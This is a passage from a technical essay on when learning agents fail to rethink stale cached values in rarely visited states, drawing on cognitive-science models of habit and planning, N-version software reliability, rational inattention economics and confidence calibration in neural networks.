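An agent may enter a rare room too few times to learn anything there, whether lucky or unlucky. It then has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. One simple way is to mix the two kinds of evidence:

estimate for this room = (n × average gain in this room + m × average gain elsewhere) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of times the agent has deliberated in the room, and m is how much weight it gives to its experience elsewhere. If m is 10 and the agent deliberates on 5% of visits, then after 10,000 decisions it has deliberated about 500 times in the common rooms, and results from those rooms make up 98% of the estimate for them. It has deliberated in the rare room 0.5 times on average, and results from that room make up about 5% of its estimate.

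This dependence on other rooms produces too little deliberation only if deliberating seldom pays in those rooms. In the key example it seldom does, because frequent visits keep the cached values there accurate. Those visits therefore also teach the agent that deliberation is useless. (A program that decides which questions a language model should think about can make a similar mistake, by giving every question the treatment that suits most of them.)

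If the locks in the common rooms changed between visits, cached values would quickly become outdated and deliberating would be worthwhile nearly everywhere. The agent would expect the same in the rare room, so it would deliberate there and discover that its cached value was no longer correct. The third premise of the argument is therefore true only in worlds where common situations are stable.

Even then, thinking too little can last longer than thinking too much. Suppose deliberating is worth 0.25 in the rare room and nothing elsewhere, and carries a penalty of 0.1. By the formula above, the agent must deliberate seven times in the rare room before its estimate of deliberation's value there exceeds the penalty. It deliberates on only 5% of its visits, so this takes 140 visits, or 140,000 decisions. If deliberating is instead worth 0.25 elsewhere and nothing in the rare room, the agent deliberates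 on every visit to the rare room, and its estimate falls to the penalty after 15 visits, or 15,000 decisions. In this example, thinking too little lasts about nine times as long as thinking too much. If the agent visits the room only a handful of times, it corrects neither error, and which one it makes depends on its experience in the common rooms.

The right features can reduce the problem. Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two methods of sorting a list of numbers. One was quick for lists that were short or nearly in order, and the other was better for long lists that were nearly in reverse. People practised on 11 lists, and the nearly reversed ones had at most 16 numbers. When they were later given long, nearly reversed lists, they picked the better method 82% of the time. They had learned what made each method slow, so they could choose well in a situation they had not practised.

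An agent can learn to deliberate in the rare state but not in the common ones only if its features distinguish them. Lieder and Griffiths define the best rule for choosing a strategy as the one with the highest average value, with each problem weighted by how often it occurs. If the rare room looks the same as the common rooms, always deliberating gains a net 0.15 on one decision in 1,000 and loses 0.1 on each of the other 999. The best rule on average is then never to deliberate, and more training would only make the agent more certain of it.

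Callaway and colleagues' program, described earlier, avoids this difficulty because its features, such as the expected gain from perfect information, apply even in states it has never seen. But it calculates these features from its own beliefs, so when it is certain of a stale value, the features show no benefit from deliberating.

### When people try too hard

There is evidence that people can carry the opposite lesson into a new situation and put in too much effort. In *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) showed people color names printed in a different color, such as the word "red" in blue. Reading the word is nearly automatic, while naming the print color takes effort. On every trial, people could do either, but only one earned points, and they had to work out which from the word and the color.

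In the first 320 trials, certain print colors, and later certain words, signalled that naming the color would be rewarded. No trial contained two of these signals. Of the next 200 trials, 40 combined a color and a word that had each been a signal, and on those trials only reading the word was rewarded. The Learned Value of Control model adds up the weights of the features present. If the color and the word each add 0.5 to the predicted value of control, together they add 1, so the model predicts that people will make the effort to name the color even though only reading the word is rewarded.

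The 30 participants were split into three groups of ten. Trials with only one of the signals, on which naming the color was still the better choice, made up 0%, 20% or 50% of the second phase. More of these trials should strengthen the signals, and groups that had more of them did mistakenly name the color more often when both signals appeared. The odds of this mistake were also about twice as high on double-signal trials as on comparison trials, where reading was the better choice but neither feature had favored one task over the other. People improved over the 40 trials, probably because they began to learn about the combination, but they were still making the mistake at the end.

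These results are surprising because people usually avoid mental effort. They show that a learned estimate can lead people to use too much control as well as too little, depending on what they learned before. However, naming a color is much simpler than planning, and the double-signal trials were new rather than rare, since they made up a fifth of the second phase.

On the comparison trials, people named the color more often in the groups that saw more single-signal trials, even though the two kinds of trial had no colors or words in common. The model had not predicted this. Bustamante and colleagues suggest that people learn the general value of control faster than its value for a particular feature, and the model reproduced the result when they changed it to learn this way. This supports the idea that people with little specific evidence fall back on a general estimate, but the explanation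 came after the data. The general estimate also can't have been a simple average of how often effort was rewarded, because naming the color was rewarded on half of the trials in every group.

The model can plan too much even without such a reversal of the rules. *How do people learn how to plan?* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applied the Learned Value of Computation model to 39 people in a route-planning task like the spider's maze. The model matched their average improvement well but kept planning long after they would have stopped. Adding a separate rule for when to stop planning brought its behavior closer to theirs.

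An earlier experiment by Krebs and colleagues may show people learning to exert too little control, which is the error the argument needs. They paid people for naming certain print colors, say green. The words never predicted payment, yet people did worse when the word "green" appeared in another color. In simulations by Lieder and colleagues, the model did worse too. When the word "green" was printed in green, reading the word and naming the color gave the same answer, so control brought little benefit. The model therefore learned to exert less control whenever it saw the word, even when the color differed and control was necessary. But Bustamante and colleagues point out that people might have held back because they dislike effort, which is why their own experiment looked for people exerting too much control.

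## How often do the two failures coincide, and what do they cost?

A joint failure in the rare room occurs when the cached value is wrong and the deliberation estimate is too low to make the agent think again. If rare visits cause both errors, they will be concentrated in the same states, even if each is uncommon overall. Multiplying their overall rates would then underestimate how often they coincide, because that calculation assumes the errors are independent.

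### Why the error rates cannot simply be multiplied

Let v(s) be the chance that the cached value is wrong when the agent is in state s. Let m(s) be the chance that the deliberation estimate for s is mistakenly low, so that the agent doesn't deliberate in a state where deliberating is worth its cost on average. Suppose that the errors are independent within each state. In other words, once we know which room the agent is in, finding out that the cached value is wrong tells us nothing more about the deliberation estimate. The chance of joint failure in that room is then v(s) × m(s), and the average over all decisions is

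P(joint failure) = E[v] × E[m] + Cov(v, m)

E is the average over states, weighted by visit frequency, so E[v] and E[m] are the overall error rates. Cov is the covariance:

Cov(v, m) = Σ μ(s) × (v(s) − E[v]) × (m(s) − E[m])

The covariance is positive when both errors tend to be likely in the same states. Multiplying the overall rates gives only the first term of the formula and leaves the covariance out.

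Suppose that v and m are both 0.9 in the rare room, where the agent makes one decision in 1,000, and both 0.001 in the common rooms. Each overall error rate is then 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.19%. Multiplying the two rates would give one joint failure in about 277,000 decisions, but the actual rate is about one in 1,230, roughly 225 times as high. More than 99% of these joint failures happen in the rare room, where both failures occur on 81% of visits.

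The overall error rates don't show how often the two failures coincide. A second agent might have two rare rooms, each visited once in 1,000 decisions. Its cached value is wrong 90% of the time in one room, its deliberation estimate is too low 90% of the time in the other, and all its other error rates are 0.1%. Both overall error rates are still 0.19%, the same as the first agent's, but joint failures happen only once in about 357,000 decisions, so the first agent has 290 times as many.

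The formula leaves out mistakes the agent makes in the common rooms. If it never deliberates in those rooms, it also acts on the 0.1% of cached values there that are wrong. These mistakes are about as frequent as the joint failures, but they don't come from an error in the deliberation estimate, because skipping deliberation is the right rule for those rooms on average.

The errors may also be linked within a state. For example, if the agent is certain about an outdated value, it expects no gain from deliberating. Joint failures are then even more common than the formula predicts.

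### The same problem in software

This result comes from research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The usual argument for the method assumes that the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they usually won't. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both programs fail is

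E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, so the programs fail together more often than they would if we could simply multiply their separate failure probabilities.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If we choose the condition at random and toss both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The results are linked only because the coins share the same condition, not because one coin affects the other.

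The covariance depends on how much the difficulty varies across rooms, not on how high it is. If the agent's deliberation estimate were too low half the time in every room, the covariance would be zero. Joint failures would still be slightly more common than in the first example, at 0.00095 per decision, because the agent would leave half of all wrong values unexamined.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs written by different methods, which may be prone to fail on different inputs. A covariance then replaces the variance. This version fits the agent better, because the agent learns its cached values and its deliberation estimates from different feedback. The covariance can be negative, and the two errors then coincide less often than independent errors would, as they do for the agent with two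 rare rooms.

The effect can be large even when most inputs are easy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs never make any program fail, and each of the rest has a 10% to 70% chance of making a randomly chosen program fail. Such a program fails on 0.58% of inputs overall. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

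Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

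Some programmers made the same mistake, such as several who forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. But programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases, but this made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

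Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend beyond the one problem they used. Supporters of N-version programming also criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. However, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and found the same pattern. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

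Combining programs still helped. Single programs failed 387 tests on average, but groups of three that took a majority vote failed only 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve language models on 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. By analogy, a deliberation estimate that often fails when the cached value does is still a useful safeguard, but much weaker than its overall accuracy suggests.

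These experiments show that a shared cause can make separate safeguards fail together, but the shared cause in software is that some inputs are harder to handle, so they don't show that rare visits have this effect on a learning agent. If anything, the agent's errors have more reason to coincide, because it trains both estimates on the same visits, whereas the programmers worked separately. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar concern, that debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs' remaining failures more alike.

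Training could do the same to the agent. Suppose both error rates in the common rooms start at 5% and training lowers them to 0.1%, while both stay at 90% in the rare room. Each overall error rate falls about 27-fold, but joint failures fall only about fourfold. Joint failures are 1.3 times as common as the product of the two overall error rates before training, and 225 times as common afterwards. Training has improved the agent but made its overall error rates a much worse guide to how often both errors happen at once.

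### When neglecting the rare room is the best rule

The agent may lose very little from joint failures. If it loses 0.5 each time, as when it picks up a worthless key instead of walking past, the average loss in the first example is 0.0004 per decision. Whether this loss is worth preventing depends largely on whether the agent can recognise the rare room.

If it can, it can deliberate only there, which pays whenever the gain exceeds the 0.1 that deliberating costs. If it can't tell the rooms apart, it has to deliberate everywhere. In 1,000 decisions it then spends 100 on deliberating and benefits once, assuming that deliberation gains nothing in the common rooms. The gain from rethinking in the rare room therefore has to exceed

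c / μ = 0.1 / 0.001 = 100

An open chest is worth 1, so a single rethink would have to save the value of 100 chests to break even. Deliberating on a random tenth of decisions doesn't lower this threshold, because it reduces the gains and losses from deliberation in the same proportion.

If the agent stores the result, one deliberation can prevent several later mistakes. In the earlier example, the agent would otherwise pick up the useless key seven times before learning to walk past it. Preventing all seven mistakes is worth 3.5, still far below 100, so never deliberating remains the better rule when the stakes are modest.

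Even a rough way of recognising the rare room can make deliberation worthwhile at much lower stakes. Suppose a warning signal appears on 90% of visits to the rare room and 1% of visits to the common ones. If the agent deliberates only when it sees the signal, about 11 in 12 of its deliberations are false alarms. But the break-even stake falls from 100 to about 1.2, because the agent no longer deliberates on 99% of its visits to the common rooms.

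### How much should an agent prepare for rare events?

Economists have studied a similar choice, in which people decide in advance how much to think about unlikely situations. In *Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018), Maćkowiak and Wiederholt model people who plan for both normal and unusual times but can process only a limited amount of information. An earlier working paper, *Inattention to Rare Events* (2011), gives the details. When situation j occurs, the expected loss from choosing a poor action is

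loss in j = δ × U × 2^(−2κ)

Here δ is how costly mistakes are in that situation, U is how uncertain the person is about the right action before thinking, and κ is how many bits of thought the person has given it. Each extra bit cuts the loss to a quarter. People spread a fixed number of bits across the two situations so as to minimise their expected loss overall. They do best when

probability of unusual times × loss in unusual times = probability of normal times × loss in normal times

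If unusual times are 1,000 times less likely than normal times, the expected loss when they occur is 1,000 times larger than in normal times. If mistakes in unusual times do more harm, people think more about those times, but the ratio stays the same. This rule applies as long as people give both situations some thought. If the two situations differ only in probability, people with fewer than about five bits available ignore the rare one completely. With eight bits, they use about 6.5 on normal times and 1.5 on unusual ones.

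Doing badly in a rare situation is therefore not evidence of poor reasoning on its own. But under the best allocation, normal and unusual times each account for half of the total expected loss. If every joint failure causes the key-collecting agent the same loss, more than 99% of its loss from joint failures occurs in the rare room. Under this model, an agent that could recognise that room should think more there.

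The people in the model also know how likely each situation is and how harmful mistakes would be. Their neglect is deliberate, whereas the agent's comes from a mistaken estimate. In an extension, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt let people learn the probability of a rare event from experience. In their example, people start with the correct estimate of 1%. After 100 uneventful periods their estimate has fallen to 0.5%, so they prepare even less, although the danger hasn't changed. A single occurrence brings the estimate back to about 1%.

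If people bear all the consequences of their own mistakes and nobody else's actions affect them, the amount of preparation that is best for them is also best for society. This changes when limited liability caps their losses and others bear the rest. People who are less prepared for rare events make worse mistakes in them, so they reach the cap more often there and gain less from preparing. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt show that limited liability therefore makes people prepare even less for rare events, and less than would be best for society. They prove this for cases where the cap protects people at least as much in rare events as in normal times, but doesn't protect them too heavily.

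People who benefit from acting alike may also prepare less because others are preparing less. Whether this is harmful depends on how their actions affect one another. When everyone thinks harder about rare events, their average action suits the circumstances better but is harder for each person to predict.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt use the model to explain the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima. After an earthquake and tsunami cut the power, workers had to release pressure from a reactor, but their emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity. They improvised, and a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building. The danger was already known, since a safety commission had discussed a similar earthquake and tsunami from the year 869 at a meeting in 2009, with company officials present. Under the model, the instructions were missing because the event was unlikely,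 managers had limited liability, and running a plant day to day teaches little about handling such an emergency. This account is plausible, but it doesn't test the model, because the researchers chose a case in which the lack of preparation had already proved disastrous.

### Rare situations are not always important ones

It would be more worrying if agents failed to rethink exactly where rethinking matters most. The covariance formula doesn't show this, because it counts failures without considering what each one costs. If L(s) is the loss from a joint failure in state s, the average loss per decision is

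Σ μ(s) × v(s) × m(s) × L(s)

In this formula, L(s) need not be large when μ(s) is small. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model also has separate quantities for how likely a situation is and how much mistakes matter in it. Many rare situations are trivial, like the room with the useless key, so showing that rare situations also have high stakes takes a separate argument.

Littlewood and colleagues describe nuclear protection systems, which act only when a reactor enters a potentially dangerous state. Good engineering makes those states rare, and a failure in one of them can be catastrophic. More generally, agents and their designers try to avoid situations where mistakes have serious consequences, which tends to make those situations uncommon. This gives some reason to expect rarity and high stakes to go together, but how often they do will vary by environment.

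High stakes can also prompt more thought. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue that people with little time to decide should give extra weight to the most important possible outcomes, even if other outcomes are more likely. Their model, which simulates extreme outcomes more often, reproduces several human biases, including overestimating how often extreme events happen. This extra weight might protect people from neglecting rare disasters, but only once they have begun to think about the possible outcomes. An agent may never do so if a stale value makes an action look safe.

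### How to measure the overlap

No known study has measured the covariance between these two errors in a trained agent. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that designers must measure how strongly failures depend on each other instead of assuming it, and the software experiments suggest how to do so. For a particular agent, researchers can record whether each error is present in each test and calculate the covariance directly, without assuming that the errors are independent within each state.

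To do this, researchers would train the agent, change its environment, and update its internal model to match. They would then switch off further learning, so that the tests don't correct the agent's values, and place it in 1,000 rare situations and 1,000 common ones. In each, they would record which action it would take from its cached values and whether its deliberation estimate would lead it to deliberate. They would then make it deliberate regardless and measure the gain from deliberating.

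The cached value counts as wrong if deliberation finds a better action. The agent's estimate of the gain from deliberating counts as wrong if it is too low to justify deliberating, even though the average gain over several visits to the same situation is high enough. These tests work only if deliberation gives the right answer. The agent's model may be poor in rare situations, so researchers would need an independent check. As their check, Knight and Leveson used a separate program that had already undergone several million tests.

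Testing equal numbers of rare and common situations makes the overlap much easier to measure. In 10,000 ordinary decisions, the agent from the first example would visit the rare room about ten times and have about eight joint failures, so the estimated failure rate would typically be off by about 35%. With 1,000 tests in rare situations, it would typically be off by about 1.5%. To recover the rate in ordinary use, researchers would multiply each result by μ(s)/q(s), where q(s) is the share of tests in that situation. Knight and Leveson also concentrated on unusual events, and estimated that their million tests covered about twenty years of normal operation if such events happened every ten minutes.

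Ordinary testing can also be falsely reassuring. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The agent in the example has a joint failure rate of 0.00081, which is below that limit, even though it fails on 81% of its visits to the rare room.

The same tests can help show whether rarity links the errors. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, Nogueira and colleagues calculate the number of failures they would be expected to share by chance as F₁ × F₂ / T. They analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately, because a few hard cases can otherwise make failures look more closely linked than they are.

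Suppose an agent makes each of two errors in 900 of 1,000 rare tests and one of 1,000 common tests, and makes both together in 810 of the rare tests. If the errors were independent across all 2,000 tests, we would expect only about 406 joint failures, so they appear strongly linked. Within the rare tests alone, however, we would expect 900 × 900 / 1,000 = 810 joint failures, exactly the number observed. The difference between rare and common situations would then account for the whole link. If researchers found more than 810 joint failures in the rare tests, something besides rarity would also be linking the errors, such as a deliberation estimate that depends on the stale value.

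## Would an agent that tracks its own uncertainty think more in rare states?

An agent that has entered a room only three times has little reason to trust its values for that room. If it tracks how uncertain its values are and deliberates whenever the uncertainty is high, it will think most in rarely visited states, contrary to the argument's conclusion. This casts doubt on the premises that a poorly trained agent tends to think too little and that it gets no signal that a value is stale. The objection holds for states in which the agent has little experience, but not for states it learned well and then stopped visiting.

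### Using whichever method is more certain

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain uses uncertainty to choose between habit and planning. In their model, each method produces a probability distribution over the value of each action, and the variance of that distribution measures the method's uncertainty. The agent uses the value from whichever method has the lower variance.

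The two methods are uncertain for different reasons. Cached values need a lot of experience because corrections pass slowly from one stored value to another. Planning is more certain early in training because anything the agent learns about one step immediately affects every plan that includes it. But a long search forces the agent to take shortcuts, which Daw and colleagues represent as noise that builds up with each step. For a lever press two steps away from food, the cached value eventually becomes more certain than planning, and the simulated animal stops responding to devaluation.

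Planning stays in control when data are scarce. Daw and colleagues also simulated a task in which two actions led to two different foods, which spread the same amount of experience over more states and actions. Even after long training, planning still gave the more certain estimate of the lever press's value, and real rats also stay sensitive to devaluation in such tasks. Data are also scarce in a rare room, so an agent built like this should plan there.

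However, this agent doesn't save any computation, because it runs planning even when the cache is in control, as Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) point out about the earlier model in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. The agent also compares only the variances of the two estimates. If planning puts the key's value at 0 and the cache puts it at 1, the agent still uses the cached value when the cache has the lower variance.

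### What perfect information would be worth

Keramati and colleagues built a model that decides whether to plan at all. Its habit system stores a mean and a variance for each action's value. After every experience, it updates both with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy observations. For simplicity, the researchers assume that planning reveals an action's exact value.

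Suppose planning would reveal that action a is really worth q. This helps only if it changes the agent's choice:

- If a looks best and q is below the second-best mean, gain(q) = second-best mean − q.
- If a does not look best and q is above the best mean, gain(q) = q − best mean.
- Otherwise, gain(q) = 0.

Because q is unknown before deliberation, the agent averages the gain over its stored distribution for a. This average, called the value of perfect information (VPI), is the agent's estimate of the value of deliberation, D(s), when deliberating would reveal the exact value of one action.

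The cost is the reward that the agent could have earned in the meantime: its average reward per unit of time, R̄, multiplied by the time that deliberation takes, τ. The agent deliberates about an action when

VPI(s,a) > R̄ × τ

Otherwise, it uses the cached mean. If the stored distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the VPI of the action that looks best has an exact formula:

VPI = σ × φ(d/σ) − d × Φ(−d/σ)

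Here, d is the action's lead over the second-best action, and σ is the standard deviation of the action's stored value. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

In the key example, suppose the cached value of picking up a key is 1 and the agent knows that walking past is worth 0.5, so d is 0.5. When σ is 1, the VPI is 0.20. When σ is 0.5, it is 0.04, and when σ is 0.1, it is almost zero. If deliberating reduces reward by 0.1, the agent deliberates only when σ is above about 0.71.

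Now suppose returns vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2, so after n visits σ is 2/√n. The agent stops deliberating after eight visits to a room. That takes about eight decisions for the common rooms and about 8,000 for the rare one. During those 8,000 decisions, the agent behaves just as someone raising the objection would expect.

The VPI also depends on how close the values are. With σ still at 1, increasing the key's lead from 0.5 to 2 cuts the VPI from 0.20 to less than 0.01. So an agent that follows this rule is least likely to recheck a stale value that beats the alternatives by a wide margin. After long training with two actions whose values clearly differ, the model that compares variances predicts continued planning, while Keramati and colleagues predict a habit. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

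### Forty trials or 240

Keramati and colleagues tested their model on a simulated devaluation experiment. To earn a reward of 1, the agent had to press a lever and then enter the magazine where food was delivered. After either 40 or 240 training trials, the researchers changed the food's value to −1 in the agent's planning system. They then tested the agent without delivering any food.

When the food lost its value after 40 trials, the VPI was still higher than the cost, so the agent was still planning. Its chance of pressing the lever dropped at once to 50%, the same as for the other action. With longer training, the agent stopped planning after about 100 trials. When the food lost its value after trial 240, the VPI was below the cost, and the agent kept pressing as before.

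The agent calculates the VPI entirely from the habit system. After the devaluation, its planning system already contained the food's new value, but nothing prompted the agent to consult it. The habit system's means and variances had not changed, because Keramati and colleagues did not run that system during the devaluation. The cached value and the estimated value of deliberating therefore failed for the same reason.

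But the argument was that agents fail to rethink because they have visited a state too few times, and this agent failed after 240 trials because it had visited the state so often that it became certain. The agent trained for only 40 trials, which is more like one in a rarely visited room, adapted immediately.

The simulation shows how the two failures can share a cause, but it is weak evidence that brains work this way. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* explains that reproducing the devaluation effect is a standard test for models of this kind. The model that compares variances passes it too. Keramati and colleagues also acknowledge that people can sometimes override a habit when they are told that circumstances have changed. Their model can't explain this, because instructions change the information available to the planning system without affecting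 the decision to use that system.

The heavily trained agent did eventually start planning again. No rewards arrived during the test, so its average reward rate fell and taking time to plan meant forgoing less reward. The cached values of its two actions also moved closer together, which raised the VPI. Neither change would help much in a rare room, because the average reward rate depends almost entirely on the common rooms, and a rare room's cached values change only when the agent visits it.

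The same delay appears when the rules of a task reverse. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people learned whether to respond to each of two symbols, and then the correct responses switched without warning. Their reaction times had shortened with practice but lengthened after the switch. In the simulation of this task, the agent needed several trials before its uncertainty rose enough to restart planning. If it needed ten trials in the rare room, getting them would take about 10,000 decisions. Dolan and Dayan suggest that unforeseen circumstances may return control to planning, but the agent first has to encounter them.

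People don't always respond to uncertainty by planning more. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019), 24 adults made pairs of choices to earn tokens whose values kept changing. The experiment varied how predictable the results of a choice were and whether the second choice offered two options or four. People tended to plan more when there were more options, but they fell back on habit when the results were also unpredictable. This may be sensible, since planning helps less when an agent can't predict what its actions will do. In a rare room, an agent may know as little about the results of its actions as about their values, so its uncertainty could discourage planning as well as encourage it.

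Kim and colleagues' model estimates uncertainty from accumulated prediction errors, which takes far fewer resources than storing full distributions. But an agent has to be in a state to make prediction errors there. If somebody replaces the locks while the agent is elsewhere, its uncertainty estimate stays the same until it returns.

### Once common, now rare

The number of visits tells an agent how well it learned a value, but not whether the value is still right. Suppose the agent learned a room's values from n visits while nothing was changing. It then left for t decisions, during which the true value drifted at random. If each return has variance σ₀² and each decision adds variance v to the drift, the expected squared error is

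σ₀²/n + v × t

An agent that only counts visits leaves out the second term. Suppose σ₀ = 2, as before, v = 0.0001, and the agent has been away from two rooms for 10,000 decisions, after visiting one 4 times and the other 400 times. In both rooms, picking up a key has a cached value of 1 and walking past is worth 0.5. The table compares the agent's estimates with the correct ones, using the VPI formula.

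| Room | Visits | Typical error, judging by visits | Actual typical error | Estimated value of deliberating | Actual value of deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rare | 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Once common, now rare | 400 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The benefit of deliberating exceeds its penalty of 0.1 in both rooms. The agent deliberates in the room it has always visited rarely, even though it underestimates the benefit. It doesn't deliberate in the room it used to visit often. Its cached value there is more accurate than in the other room, but the agent is far too confident in it.

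For an agent that judges its confidence by counting visits, joint failures are therefore most likely in states that it once learned well and has since seldom visited. Infrequent visits alone do not make joint failures likely, because the agent stays uncertain about a state it has visited only a few times in total.

The rare room in the original example loses this protection after enough training. After a million decisions, the agent has visited it about 1,000 times, and its uncertainty has fallen to about 0.06. If someone then replaces the locks, the agent is as unlikely to deliberate as one that never tracked its uncertainty.

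### Letting confidence fade

The agent can avoid this mistake by adding the missing term, v × t, to its variance. In the room with 400 visits, σ then rises above 0.71 after about 4,900 decisions away, so the agent deliberates when it returns. It still deliberates in the room with 4 visits, as it should.

Both models of animal behaviour contain part of this solution. Daw and colleagues assume that values may change, so old observations gradually lose their relevance and uncertainty never falls to zero. Keramati and colleagues use a Kalman filter, which assumes that each value takes small random steps over time. For a rare state, uncertainty must also keep growing while the agent is elsewhere. If the agent adds uncertainty only when it visits a state, it will return from a long absence as confident as when it left.

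Elapsed time is still a useful guide when the change is sudden, as with new locks, rather than gradual. Suppose somebody replaces the rare room's locks once in 10,000 decisions on average, and the key worked on the agent's last visit, t decisions ago. The chance that the locks have changed since then is 1 − 0.9999ᵗ. Deliberating gains 0.5 if they have changed and nothing if they haven't, so it outweighs its penalty of 0.1 once the chance exceeds 20%, which takes about 2,230 decisions. The agent returns to the rare room every 1,000 decisions on average, so only about one visit in nine follows such a long gap, and the agent is right not to deliberate on the others.

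The agent also has to know how often things change, and it learns this mostly in the common rooms. If locks there last ten times as long as in the rare room, it may assume that the rare room's locks last that long too. It would then wait about 22,300 decisions before rethinking. Gaps between visits are almost never that long, so it would almost never rethink. The number of past visits no longer makes the agent trust its old value too much, but underestimating how quickly the rare room changes still may.

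### Does a neural network's confidence work like a count?

An agent with a table can keep a count for every state. A neural network has no such counter, and researchers have to derive its confidence from its outputs or internal activity. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested whether the result behaves as a count would. They give a formula for the ideal case, in which the estimated probability of an outcome is p after N observations. If the agent initially treats every probability as equally likely, the variance of its estimate is

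p × (1 − p) / (N + 3)

More observations make the variance smaller, and with no observations p is 0.5 and the variance is at its highest.

Grefsrud and colleagues trained six kinds of program, four of them neural networks, to sort artificial data points into two classes, using between 250 and 10,000 examples. On familiar data, all six gave reasonably accurate probabilities. On points far from nearly all the training data, the standard networks, including an ensemble, gave probabilities close to 1 with almost no uncertainty. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty, and some planning agents use that disagreement to decide when to think. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that becomes less certain with distance from its data, gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty on the same points.

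The networks' confidence probably comes from how they extrapolate. The networks used ReLU, a common component that makes the output follow a straight line far from the data. The output can therefore grow without limit, and the network's final step converts large outputs into probabilities close to 0 or 1. Replacing ReLU helped only sometimes.

On one dataset, the networks' confident extrapolations happened to be right, but the networks had no data in that region to justify their confidence. Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising from their small artificial datasets. If an agent's network does behave like this, though, the objection fails even for states the agent has never visited, because a lack of data doesn't make the network uncertain.

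### Declining to answer

Confidence can also be misleading on unusual cases that do appear in the training data. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied programs that answer only when their confidence is high enough and otherwise decline, perhaps passing the case to a person. Such a program resembles an agent that acts on its cached value when confident and otherwise deliberates.

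Jones and colleagues used five datasets in which a shortcut usually gives the right answer. For instance, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a program can learn to look for the tube in an X-ray. It then misses patients with fluid who haven't yet been treated. They measured accuracy separately for groups of cases where the shortcut worked and groups where it failed.

Declining the cases in which the program was least confident improved average accuracy on all five datasets. But in a task of identifying hair color in photographs, accuracy fell for the group on which the program did worst. In that group, the more confident the program was, the more likely it was to be wrong. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, declining half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

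In a simple model, the same confidence threshold can raise accuracy for one group of questions and lower it for another. Each answer's score is the program's confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. If one group's scores follow a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the program is right 84% of the time. Declining to answer whenever its confidence is below 1 raises accuracy on the remaining answers to 96%. If another group's curve has the same width but is centred on −0.25, the threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. When the program is wrong more often than right, the threshold removes a larger share of its correct answers than of its wrong ones.

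After the locks change, the agent's outdated value for the key is wrong on every visit, so it resembles the second group. The comparison is imperfect because the agent's value was correct when it was learned, whereas the programs' shortcut never worked for some cases.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training programs to be about equally accurate on every group, after which declining to answer helped every group. But this requires knowing the groups in advance. More recently, *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) found a similar weakness in language models. It tested a method that gives a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The sets often fell well short of that rate for hard or uncommon classes. Adjusting the method separately for each class helped but did not solve the problem.

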